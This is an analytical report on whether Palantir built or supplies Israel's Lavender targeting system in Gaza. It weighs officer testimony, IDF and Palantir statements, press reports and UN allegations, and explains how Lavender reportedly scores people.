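# The claim that Palantir software powers Israel's Lavender targeting system

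## Lavender, Palantir and the claim that connects them

Lavender is an Israeli military system. Intelligence officers who used it say it scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group and marks some of them as potential targets. Palantir is a US company that sells data software to armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and businesses. Many posts and articles describe Lavender as a Palantir product. Jamie (2026), in the Substack newsletter post *‘Lavender’*, introduces the system as "Palantir's 'Lavender'" and offers no evidence for the link.

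No public evidence shows that Palantir built Lavender or supplies software for it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the investigation that revealed the system, reported that the Israeli army had developed it. Palantir denies any involvement, most fully in its *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025), addressed to the UN Special Rapporteur Francesca Albanese. The suspicion has some basis, because Palantir entered a "strategic partnership" with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. It also told Albanese that it supports its Israeli partners "across a multitude of mission sets, programs, and contexts", without listing them.

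### How Lavender works, by the officers' account

Most of what outsiders know about the mechanism comes from one line of reporting. Yuval Abraham, writing for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. He did not name them, and *Fortune* could not verify their accounts, according to Meyer (2024), *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*. Abraham and Rachel Szor later made a documentary, *NAZA*, from interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers. The film adds witnesses but is only partly a new check, because some of the testimony had already appeared in the directors' earlier articles, according to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026).

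The officers' account begins with a shortage of targets. In earlier wars, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, and an officer had to build a case against each one by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from dozens of names to tens of thousands. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's report of a cabinet exchange about two days into the war, in which the chief of staff told the prime minister that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. That count includes buildings as well as people, so Lavender cannot account for all of it.

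Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) list phone locations, communications, video footage, payments and family relations among the inputs. Balmer (2026) reported in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that officers in *NAZA* described an AI-assisted targeting system fed by thousands of hacked mobile phones.

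Engineers next train a learning algorithm on the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The algorithm identifies characteristics, or "features", that those people share, then searches for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features for a "target machine" of this kind, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. The book does not name Lavender, so these examples illustrate the method but may not be the features Lavender uses.

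Human Rights Watch (2024) says Lavender probably uses positive-unlabeled learning. Ordinary training uses confirmed examples of both classes, here militants and non-militants. Positive-unlabeled learning uses some confirmed militants and a large number of people whose status nobody has determined. The resulting score measures how closely a person resembles the people labelled as militants, so it depends on who received that label. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that they included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A model trained on such people will tend to give high scores to others who communicate as they do, many of them civilians.

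Almost every resident then has a rating from 1 to 100. Officers turn these ratings into a target list by choosing a threshold and treating everyone above it as a suspected militant. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

A human check followed. For suspected junior militants, B. said, this took about 20 seconds and consisted of confirming that the person was a man, often by voice, on the reasoning that the armed groups' military wings have no women. A strike was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", a condition that The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* stresses in its criticism of the film. But two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The air force then bombed the target's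 home, usually at night, and usually used unguided bombs for junior targets.

Lavender does not fire anything. Human Rights Watch classes it as a data processing system, not an autonomous weapon, because a person separately decides whether to attack and carries out the attack. Jamie's description of a kill system "autonomously run by AI" is wrong on that point, even though the officers describe a human role so small that one of them said he had "zero added value".

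The Israeli military disputes most of this account. In 2024 it denied that any AI system it uses identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the military called Lavender "a database that assists intelligence analysts" and said that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets. The 2024 denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The evidence that Unit 8200 has a system for scoring people therefore goes beyond anonymous testimony, but the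 claims about the 20-second check and the numbers rest on that testimony alone.

### The figures: 37,000 people and a 10 percent error rate

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, the sum is short:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked.

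This figure counts people marked, not people killed, and both of its inputs are less certain than they look. The error rate comes from about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. With a sample of 300 names, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000.

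The moving threshold is a bigger problem. A sample measures accuracy at one threshold, and a lower one lets in weaker matches. B. described 37,000 as the peak and said the total depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broad definition, he said, the machine began returning civil defence staff and police officers. If the peak came at a lower threshold than the one the staff had checked, 3,700 is probably too low.

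It is also unclear what the checkers counted as a correct answer. Abraham describes the test in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a ministry employee might meet the first definition but not the second. As a rough outside comparison, Israeli and US intelligence put Hamas's strength at 25,000 to 30,000 before the war, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* (2024). Members of Islamic Jihad may partly explain the gap between that estimate and the 37,000 targets, but a loose definition would explain it too.

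### The Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Writers often treat two other Israeli systems as part of Lavender. One of them, The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and structures as targets, while Lavender marks people. Human Rights Watch lists tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets" among The Gospel's outputs. Power targets are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population. Less is publicly known about how The Gospel works than about how Lavender does, but the military has been more open about having it. In 2023 the military said it was using The Gospel to select targets in real time, as OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported.

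The Where's Daddy? tool follows the phones of people already on a target list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered the family home. Officers entered names from Lavender's output ("you copy-paste from the lists", one said). Another recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the pace of strikes had dropped. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details.

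A company could have worked on one of these systems and had nothing to do with the others, so evidence about a supplier has to be tied to a specific system.

### What Palantir sells

Palantir has four main software platforms. Gotham, its main product for military, intelligence and police users, combines data from many sources so that analysts can search and link it. Foundry does a similar job for companies and civilian agencies. AIP (Artificial Intelligence Platform), released in 2023, lets users query and act on their data through language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Apollo installs and updates the other software on customers' systems.

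In a statement about its work for US immigration authorities, Palantir said it provides tools to integrate, manage and analyze information that customers already hold, and that it does not collect data or carry out analysis on their behalf. The company was answering its critics, and its description makes some of its products sound more clerical than they are. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that treats Lavender, The Gospel and Palantir's tools as separate systems, describes Titan, a Palantir truck with hardware and software for AI-supported targeting. The US Army has received two of these trucks. A Palantir role in Lavender therefore can't be ruled out on the ground that the company stays away from targeting.

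Still, joining data and scoring people are different jobs. Suppose an army has a phone number in one database, an address in a second and a payment record in a third. Joining software links all three to the same man and shows them on one screen, where an analyst can look up whom he called. A scoring model takes that combined record and returns a number. With the joining software alone, an analyst still has to decide whom to look into, while the model ranks the entire population before any analyst has asked about anyone.

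The two can be used together. In Rehak's account of Lavender, the military combines many kinds of data into a "data foundation", and the learning method runs on top of it. An army could combine the data in Gotham and run its own model on the result. Palantir's software would then be part of the system even though Palantir had written none of the scoring model. The army could also combine the data with its own software. The officers' descriptions fit both arrangements, so a resemblance between Lavender and Palantir's products is weak evidence of a connection.

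### Three readings of the claim

People who write that Lavender is Palantir's may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

**(a) Palantir built Lavender.** A contract or procurement record for the work, internal documents, or testimony from someone on the team that trained the model would establish this. The evidence would also have to be consistent with the known dates. The tool in the Unit 8200 lecture was first used in 2021, but Palantir says its work with Israel's defence ministry began only after the October 2023 attacks.

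**(b) Lavender uses Palantir software, or the army built it with Palantir's help.** This claim is weaker but harder to test, because a list of names doesn't show which software joined the data behind it. The evidence would have to tie a Palantir product to Lavender, such as a technical diagram, a licence for the unit that runs Lavender, or an officer's statement that the scores were computed from data in Gotham. A general contract with the defence ministry would not be enough, since a ministry can buy data software for logistics or many other purposes. Palantir's denial covers both (a) and (b), since the company says that it did not provide the technology and that it is not "involved with" Lavender.

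**(c) The Israeli military uses Palantir software somewhere else in its targeting.** This version of the claim does not involve Lavender. A contract or official statement naming a targeting unit or task would support it. In her letter to the company, Albanese asserted "reasonable grounds" to believe that AIP had been in use in Gaza since October 2023. The OECD's *Palantir AI Systems Used in Israeli Military Operations Causing Civilian Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents Palantir's role in targeting as fact. Palantir's specific denial concerns Lavender and The Gospel, so it does not rule out (c). Proof of (c) would still leave (a) and (b) unproven.

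## What insiders and the Israeli army have said about who built Lavender

The people closest to Lavender say the Israeli military's own data scientists built it. Neither of the two reports that revealed the system in April 2024 names a company that helped. This is fairly strong evidence that Palantir did not build Lavender, but weaker evidence on whether Lavender runs on software the army bought.

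### The officers' testimony

Abraham writes in his investigation, which +972 and Local Call published on 3 April 2024, that the Israeli army "has developed" Lavender. He follows the targeting process through six stages, from marking a person to bombing a house, and names no company as the developer or supplier of any system. His source closest to the builders had worked with "the military data science team that trained Lavender". This man objected to the team's use of civil defence workers as training examples, so he knew something about how it made its choices.

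The Guardian received the six officers' accounts before publication and ran its own report the same day. That report, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), is more specific about the developer, which it identifies as Unit 8200, but it names no company either. According to the officers, the unit checked a random sample of the results, and it refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters during the first few weeks of the war. The report does not attribute its sentence about the developer to any particular officer, and the rest of its testimony comes from the same six people, so the two reports should count as roughly one source.

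"Trained" also covers less than "built". Most data science teams train models with software libraries, databases and servers that other people made. According to the testimony, Israeli military staff were in charge of choosing the examples, setting the parameters and testing the results. The testimony doesn't cover the software that stored the data or the screens on which officers read the lists.

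### The military's replies

In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) wrote that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF disputed what Lavender does but did not mention who made it. On 7 April, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender (UPI, 2024), which confirmed that it exists.

The IDF (2024) published a longer account that June, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, and last updated it on 19 October 2026. The military calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that connects data points about members of armed groups. It writes that its rules apply to all tools "developed, acquired or utilized by the IDF", which would cover software that it wrote, bought or borrowed. The military dates the first operational use of The Gospel to 2021 but gives no date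 for Lavender, and it names no supplier for either.

The military describes Lavender as a database that cross-references sources, which is closer to what Palantir sells than the model for scoring people that the officers describe. The military's account therefore gives slightly more reason than the officers' to wonder whether Lavender was bought from an outside company.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests how the military's and the officers' accounts could both be partly true. In its reading, a model sorts people by their data and shows the analyst the results as a layer of recommendations. The military would then be describing the stored intelligence, and the officers the model that runs on it. The officers say that Unit 8200 sets the model's criteria. Neither the military nor the officers have said whose software stores the intelligence.

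### A tool of this kind before the war

The best evidence that Unit 8200 built such a tool itself is a February 2023 lecture by "Colonel Yoav", the head of its data science and AI centre. He gave it before outsiders had heard the name Lavender. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing the system that finds "dangerous people" as one of the most significant "tools we have built". Ynet quotes nearly the same words, and attributes the technology to Unit 8200 in its own paraphrase.

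He said the unit had used its tools during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza, where they helped to produce 200 new targets. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* adds that the unit updated its systems 150 times in 10 days. The unit's own engineers presumably made such frequent updates, which fits an in-house system better than a finished product from outside. However, a supplier's engineers posted to the unit could also have made them.

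The colonel spoke more than a year before Abraham's investigation, so he had no reason to shape his words to a dispute about Palantir, though he may have wanted credit for his unit. His statement is also on the record, unlike the officers' testimony. Its main weakness is that he did not name the tool, so Human Rights Watch inferred the link to Lavender from his description.

The 2021 book by the unit's commander at the time is weaker evidence. He published *The Human-Machine Team* under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", and five sources in Unit 8200 confirmed to Abraham that he wrote it. He argued that human analysts were a "bottleneck" in wartime and that a machine could help to create "tens of thousands of targets", and he included a short guide to building one. In his design, people choose the first features and the machine later finds more on its own. The book shows that the head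 of the unit had thought about the design in some detail, but it is a proposal and doesn't rule out that the army later bought such a system.

In a July 2026 essay for the New York Review of Books, which Your Democracy reposted as *an elite outfit within israel's intelligence directorate looks for kids to kill*, Sophia Goodfriend traces The Gospel and Lavender to more than a decade of Israeli military experiments. One early project tried to predict "lone wolf" attacks. Developers took the telecommunications records and social media accounts of known attackers, treated features such as marital status as predictors, and trained an algorithm to look for similar features among Palestinians in the occupied territories. The algorithm scored people from one to ten. An intelligence officer who trained conscripts in the late 2010s told Goodfriend, "You basically wanted to pick the top 10,000 out of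 the entire population."

This is the same method Lavender uses, applied to narrower data. Goodfriend also did her own interviews, so her account of the earlier system doesn't depend on the six officers Abraham interviewed.

Unit 8200 seems to have had the skills to build Lavender without Palantir. Zeteo's *Big Tech Is Powering Israel's AI War Machine* cites a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, on Israel's efforts to embed AI in its military, which include empowering the unit to build the military's own AI. Sylvia's *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025) draws on +972's reporting to describe a language model that the unit created and trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. Analysts can ask it questions about specific people. This evidence removes one possible argument for Palantir's involvement, that the army could not have managed without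 it, but doesn't prove that the unit built Lavender alone.

The term "in-house" may also not rule out work by contractors. The blog post *medusa dont be stranger* (2025) reproduces part of an article in which a veteran called Ben, who served in an intelligence unit devoted to big data and machine learning in 2014, said that his base hosted many private contractors. This source is weak and concerns a period nine years before the war, so it doesn't show that any company worked on Lavender. It does suggest that an officer could honestly say "we built it" about a project that contractors had worked on.

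The dates line up as follows.

| Date | Event | Does it show a working tool for scoring people before January 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010s | The military scores Palestinians for "lone wolf" risk, by Goodfriend's account | Yes, but an earlier system |
| 2021 | Unit 8200's commander publishes his book | No, it is a proposal |
| May 2021 | Unit 8200 uses its tool in Gaza, by the colonel's account | Yes: Lavender or a close relative |
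| February 2023 | The colonel describes the tool in public | Yes, and news reports from the time confirm the talk |
| About 21 October 2023 | The army approves sweeping use of Lavender's lists, by the account of Abraham's sources | Yes, and this is Lavender by name |
| January 2024 | Palantir and Israel's defence ministry announce their strategic partnership | |
| 3 April 2024 | +972, Local Call and the Guardian reveal Lavender | |
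| 18 June 2024 | The IDF publishes its longer account | No, it gives no date for Lavender |

Lavender's starting date is less certain than it may look in the table. Abraham writes that the army developed it to create human targets "in the current war", but also that officers had used its lists as an auxiliary tool before the approval in October. If Lavender was entirely new, its makers had about two weeks after the 7 October attacks to train it, run it on most of Gaza's population and test a sample. It seems much more likely that the army extended the 2021 tool to cover junior militants.

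Either way, by this account the army was using Lavender more than two months before the partnership, so Lavender can't have come from it. The dates don't rule out an earlier, undisclosed contract. The army could also have added Palantir software later, since a system that gets 15 updates a day in wartime may have changed a good deal since 2021.

### *NAZA* and the reporting of 2026

The documentary *NAZA* premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. It has 24 interviewees, most of them intelligence officers. That is four times as many as Abraham had in April 2024, though the two groups may overlap. In their article about the film for +972 Magazine, Abraham and Szor name no supplier of any targeting system. They describe the film's subject as "orders, policies, and patterns of operation", so it is unlikely to cover procurement. The film will be free to watch on the Guardian's website from 7 December,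 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza documentary NAZA to stream free online from December 7*, and viewers can then check whether any soldier in it mentions a company.

The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* (2026) faults the film's "questionable sourcing" and lack of investigative rigour. That criticism concerns the allegation that Israel disregarded civilian deaths. The Israeli military answered the film in October 2026, and the public account it updated that month still doesn't identify who made Lavender.

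In a +972 article dated 30 November 2026, Ben Daniel argues that AI enabled the army to kill on a scale its older procedures could not sustain. He names no company in the opening part of the article.

### How much the silence about Palantir counts

Abraham and his colleagues are interested in corporate suppliers. In a follow-up to the Lavender investigation, +972 Magazine warned that "entire swaths of the global civilian technology sector may be implicated" in the killing. Abraham later named some of the companies that serve the Israeli state, and +972 Magazine's *Yuval Abraham Archives* summarises what he found:

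- **Microsoft.** The Israeli army had used the company's servers to store millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls. In September 2025, Abraham reported that Microsoft had revoked Unit 8200's access to cloud services after +972 revealed this.
- **Google and Amazon.** In October 2025, a joint investigation reported the terms that the two companies had accepted to win Project Nimbus, a lucrative Israeli contract. They agreed to disregard their own terms of service, and to tip Israel off if a foreign court demanded its data.

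The Microsoft findings concern storage and the Nimbus findings concern contract terms, and neither summary mentions who wrote Lavender's model. But the findings show that Abraham can get this kind of information and publishes it when he has it. Palantir was already a well-known military supplier in April 2024, and naming it would have made the Lavender story bigger, so its absence from his report is some evidence against its involvement.

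Palantir's absence from the April 2024 article is only limited evidence that it wasn't involved. The article doesn't mention Microsoft either, and the storage of intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers became public later.

The officers may not have known. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each name doesn't need to know which company's software joined the phone records to the address. They may also have held back, because naming a secret supplier could help investigators work out who had talked. The soldiers in *NAZA* feared retaliation and insisted that the directors conceal their identities. That risk has grown since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called for the prosecution of the film's participants for "severe information security offenses", in The Jerusalem Post's wording.

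A rough calculation helps to show how differently the silence bears on the first two readings of the claim. Let p be the chance that the reporters would have learned of Palantir's role and published it, if Palantir had one. If Palantir had no role, they would certainly have been silent about it. Then:

odds after the silence = odds before × (1 − p)

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance (p) that the sources would have mentioned Palantir if it had built Lavender, which is reading (a), because a source who worked with the training team would probably have noticed. Suppose p is only 20 percent for reading (b), that Lavender uses some Palantir software or that the company helped. Both numbers are guesses and could be off by 10 points or more. Since the sources did not mention Palantir, someone who began at 50 percent on each reading should fall to about 17 percent on (a), but only to about 44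 percent on (b). Testimony from one engineer on the training team, or from whoever handled the unit's software licences, would do more to settle (b) than testimony from another 20 officers who used the lists.

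## What is on record about Palantir's work for Israel

Palantir says the Israeli military has used its software since the early months of the Gaza war. None of the documented uses involves Lavender. An Israeli newspaper reported in January 2024 that Unit 8200, which developed Lavender, had examined Palantir's system and rejected it. But Palantir has described only part of its work for Israel, and the contract for it is not public.

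### Before October 2023

Accounts differ on when Palantir started in Israel. Mizroch, in *The Controversial Company Betting Big on Israel*, dates its first activities there to 2013, under Shyam Sankar, now its chief technology officer. The Quaker organisation AFSC, which campaigns against the company, says in *Palantir Technologies Inc* that Palantir began supplying tools in 2014. Palantir has an office in Tel Aviv and an Israeli subsidiary, according to Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies working with the Israeli military.

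AFSC writes that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had used Gotham for "nearly a decade" before October 2023. It adds that Israeli military intelligence tried Gotham in 2014 but chose an internal system instead. AFSC credits both claims to a single source, which it doesn't name but which is probably *The Philosopher in the Valley* (2025), Michael Steinberger's biography of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. A reader's notes on the book (Book Summaries, *The Philosopher in the Valley*) contain the same phrase about the Mossad and add that it initially got the software at a discount. The notes don't mention the 2014 trial, so the origin of that claim is less certain.

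If the trial happened, it counts somewhat against a Palantir role in Lavender. Unit 8200 belongs to military intelligence, and choosing to keep an internal system in 2014 would fit later accounts that the unit built its own tools.

AFSC reports that a source linked Palantir to predictive tools that Israel used between 2014 and 2017 to arrest hundreds of Palestinians on suspicion that they might commit violence. The *Palantir Company Complicity Profile* from the BDS Movement, the Palestinian-led boycott campaign, makes a similar claim and dates the supply of these "predictive systems" to September 2015. The description resembles the "lone wolf" project that Goodfriend treats as a forerunner of Lavender. If Palantir had a role in that project, it would be linked to Lavender's history, though not necessarily to Lavender itself. But neither group quotes a document or witness that ties Palantir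 to the tools, and Goodfriend attributes the project to the Israeli military. Palantir told Albanese that it has never supported predictive policing in Israel.

### The strategic partnership of January 2024

Karp and his co-founder Peter Thiel met Israeli defence officials in Tel Aviv on 11 January 2024. The next day Josh Harris, an executive vice president, told Bloomberg that the two sides had "mutually agreed to harness Palantir's advanced technology in support of war-related missions" (Newman, 2024, *Thiel’s Palantir, Israel Agree Strategic Partnership for Battle Tech*). He said the partnership aimed to "significantly aid" the defence ministry "in addressing the current situation in Israel".

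Newman noted that Palantir gave no further details, "including what technology would be provided", and then described AIP as a recent Palantir product that can analyze enemy targets and propose battle plans. Later writers treated this background sentence as a term of the deal. On 29 January, Globes' *What is Palantir doing in Israel?* said Bloomberg had reported that Israel was set to buy AIP. The BDS Movement writes that the collaboration "includes the deployment" of AIP, and inserts "Gaza" in brackets into Harris's sentence about war-related missions. Palantir did not confirm that it was supplying AIP when it announced the partnership, but it did so later.

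Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, understood that Palantir was involved in logistics and manpower management for the military and did not work with military intelligence. Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had both examined the system and decided not to hire the company. One difficulty was that Palantir sends its own analysts along with the software, so an agency has to discuss classified information with employees of a foreign company and comes to depend on them. Palantir expected revenue in the tens of millions of dollars from its agreement with Israel, compared with total revenue of $2.23 billion in 2023.

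This is the most direct evidence on Palantir and Unit 8200 from outside the company. Globes does not identify its sources for the refusal, and the one unnamed industry figure it quotes argued for buying from Israeli firms instead, so rivals may have helped shape the story. But the article appeared two months before Lavender became public knowledge, so its sources for the refusal were not trying to rebut the claim that Palantir had built Lavender.

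### The products and what the army does with them

About a week later, on Palantir's February 2024 earnings call, Sankar told investors that the company had "surged support to Israel", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He said this was so that the military and intelligence services could use Gotham, Foundry, AIP and Gaia, which displays data on a live map. He described a growing list of uses: "tactical command and control, visual intelligence, forensics, readiness, and production".

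Readiness and production could be the logistics work that Globes described. The other three are closer to combat. Command and control means directing forces in the field and can include passing targets to the units that will strike them. Sankar's statement therefore somewhat supports reading (c), that the Israeli military uses Palantir software somewhere in its targeting, though he did not mention targets. He also did not list scoring a population for links to armed groups.

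Sankar was speaking to investors and had a reason to make the list sound long, but he was better placed than Globes to know which products the company had supplied. His mention of "intelligence services" may not contradict Globes, because he could have meant the Mossad. The notes on Steinberger's book are harder to reconcile with the newspaper's account. According to Book Summaries, the Mossad, the Shin Bet and the military all sought Palantir's software after 7 October, and the company rented a second floor in Tel Aviv for intelligence analysts who needed tutorials. Agencies that had refused the software before the war may have changed their minds once the war began.

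The BDS Movement quotes the American journalist James Bamford as saying that Palantir gave "an enormous amount of assistance to Unit 8200 in terms of targeting", which flatly contradicts Globes. The group dates this help to "at least 2013", but the quotation gives no date or source.

The BDS Movement reports that Palantir confirmed in November 2023 that Israel uses its Government Web Services. On the February call, Sankar described this product as infrastructure that Palantir had built to install and update its own programs on customers' networks, including about 100 with no outside connections, and was now letting other developers use for theirs. An army team could write a scoring model, keep all the data in its own databases and use Palantir's infrastructure only to send out new versions. That would make reading (b) true, but only in a limited sense. There is no evidence that Unit 8200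 did this, though such use could go unnoticed.

No public document gives the contract's length or other terms, or names the units that hold licences. Public documents also don't show what Israeli users ask AIP to do, or whether the data they give it includes surveillance of Gaza's residents. Sankar's list would be accurate whether AIP was summarising maintenance reports or proposing strikes.

### The Steinberger biography

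The book by Steinberger, a contributor to The New York Times Magazine, has the most specific claims about Israeli operations. Middle East Eye's *Israel used Palantir technology in its 2024 Lebanon pager attack, book claims* wrongly attributes the book to Karp in its opening. The Libertarian Institute's *New Book* (2025) quotes Steinberger as writing that the Israeli military used Palantir's software "in several raids in Gaza in which hostages were freed". The software also helped with the handover of captives whom Hamas released. Separately, a retired intelligence analyst organised volunteers who used Foundry to identify hostages from Hamas videos and social media posts.

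Steinberger's claims about Lebanon come closer to describing a role in targeting. He writes that Israel used Palantir's technology in the 2024 operations that "decimated Hezbollah's top leadership", and in the attack that September in which thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies exploded. He also writes that demand from Israel was so great that Palantir sent a team of engineers from London to help get users online.

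The Libertarian Institute points out that the book does not explain what the software did in the pager attack. Former Israeli intelligence officials have said the attack took years to prepare. If Palantir's work for the defence ministry began only after October 2023, the company probably had no part in most of that preparation, unless the Mossad was already using Gotham for it.

Such claims also call for caution because Palantir benefits when people connect it with a successful operation, and its staff may overstate its role. Steinberger himself describes how they used a rumour that the company had helped to find Osama bin Laden. "We dropped it in every meeting", a former employee told him, according to Book Summaries, but two former CIA analysts who had worked on the hunt insisted that Palantir had played no part.

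People who worked at Palantir told Steinberger that the company had not helped develop the targeting systems +972 had reported on. Their statements add little to the official denials, since they come from the same company, which has strong reason to avoid being linked to Lavender. But Steinberger accepted some claims about Palantir's work in Lebanon and Gaza that were awkward for the company, and he reported nothing that ties it to Lavender.

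### The coordination centre for Gaza

The next documented work was for the US military, which in October 2025 set up the Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, about 20 km from the Gaza Strip, to carry out the Trump administration's plan for the territory. Who Profits reports that American and German personnel appeared there that November in front of a screen showing Palantir software. According to an article reposted by Transcend, the Palantir product at the center is Maven, a US military system for surveillance and targeting that runs on the company's software.

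Israeli officers attend the centre, so they may see what Maven displays. If so, Palantir software could inform Israeli decisions about Gaza, which is worth investigating under reading (c). But Maven's presence there has no bearing on who built Lavender, because the centre opened two years after the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists, and Maven belongs to the US military.

### Storebrand's sale and Albanese's allegations

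In October 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its Palantir shares, worth $24 million. AFSC and the BDS Movement both report that Storebrand was concerned that Palantir's work for Israel might put it at risk of violating international humanitarian law and human rights. Neither mentions Lavender as a reason for the sale. The sale is evidence of how Storebrand judged that risk and little more, since an asset manager can sell shares without establishing which systems a company supplied.

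In a letter to Palantir dated 22 April 2025, Albanese described AIP as a product that supports "target identification, threat prediction and automated battle planning", and wrote that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe it had been in use in Gaza since October 2023. UN investigators often use that standard, which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

Palantir quoted this passage in its reply of 22 May but answered a different allegation. It told Albanese that her language gave "further currency" to the claim that it had developed The Gospel and Lavender, and it denied that claim. The passage names neither system. Palantir did not say whether the Israeli military uses AIP, but Sankar had told investors fifteen months earlier that the company was helping the military use it. The supply of AIP is therefore well documented, but its use in Gaza from October 2023 is not,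 because Sankar gave no place or starting date.

Albanese kept the allegation in a report that July. Middle East Eye quotes her as finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir had provided three things:

- **"Automatic predictive policing technology".** Palantir had denied this in May.
- **"Core defence infrastructure" for building and deploying military software quickly.** This closely matches Government Web Services, which Palantir reportedly confirmed that Israel uses.
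- **AIP.** Albanese wrote that it allows "real-time battlefield data integration for automated decision making". Sankar's statement supports the supply, but doesn't show that Israel uses AIP to automate decisions.

According to Middle East Eye, the report also describes the systems that generated targets in Gaza as developed by the Israeli military. So the most prominent UN accusation against Palantir does not depend on the company having built Lavender.

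### The denials

Palantir set out its position in two letters a month apart. Courtney Bowman, Palantir's director of privacy and civil liberties, signed the first, which answered two critical articles that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had sent the company for comment. In that letter, Palantir (2025) wrote that it has "no relationship to these programs and their use". The second was the reply to Albanese.

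| | Letter of 21 April 2025 | Letter of 22 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work in Israel | Before 7 October 2023 | "Long" before 7 October 2023 |
| Customers before the war | Not stated | Civilian agencies only |
| Start of work for the defence ministry | Not stated; refers to the partnership announced in January 2024 | After the attacks of 7 October 2023 |
| Lavender and The Gospel | Both "pre-date" the partnership; Palantir has no relationship to either | Palantir did not provide the technology and is not involved with either |
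| Where's Daddy? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's UK operations, repeated the denial on the BBC's *Politics Live* in April 2026, saying "We have nothing to do with" Lavender and Gospel (Methven 2026, *Palantir's 'Progressive' Manifesto*). Methven also reports that Palantir answered accusations from Amnesty International by saying it was proud to support Israeli missions "in other programs and contexts", the wording of the April letter.

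The April letter's argument from dates fits what is known of Lavender's history, but it doesn't rule out the army adding Palantir software later. It also relies on the date the partnership was announced, and the company's work for the defence ministry may have started earlier. The May letter says only that this work began in the wake of the 7 October attacks.

The rest of the wording closes most of that gap. "No relationship to these programs and their use" covers the present as well as the past, and so does the May statement that Palantir is not "involved with" either system. Both statements would be hard to reconcile with a contract to connect Gotham to Lavender. Palantir could still be honestly mistaken if the army connected the two itself, on a closed network, without telling the company. Globes reports that customers can't run the software without Palantir's staff, which makes this less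 likely.

According to both letters, Palantir worked in Israel before the war. Only the second identifies the customers, and its claim that they were all civilian agencies is the weakest part of the company's account. The Mossad answers to the prime minister, not the defence ministry, so Palantir may count it as civilian, though few readers would guess that from the letter. The reported 2014 trial by military intelligence is inconsistent with that claim, unless the company doesn't count a trial as providing software. Globes also wrote that Karp had signed an "upgraded" agreement with the ministry in January 2024, which is compatible with the May letter if the original agreement dated from the last months of 2023.

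A broader claim in the same letter raises similar doubts. Palantir wrote that it has not supported predictive policing "anywhere else" either, but Book Summaries records that the Los Angeles police used its software extensively for that purpose. The two may define predictive policing differently, since software that maps a suspect's associates doesn't necessarily predict crimes. Even so, Palantir seems willing to make sweeping denials that depend on a narrow meaning of a term. Its statements about Lavender leave less room for this because they name the system.

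AFSC notes that Palantir has not denied a role in Where's Daddy? and suggests that the company might power that system. The omission is a reason to ask Palantir, but it isn't evidence of involvement. Palantir was answering claims about Lavender and The Gospel, and it may have left out Where's Daddy? because nobody had asked about it.

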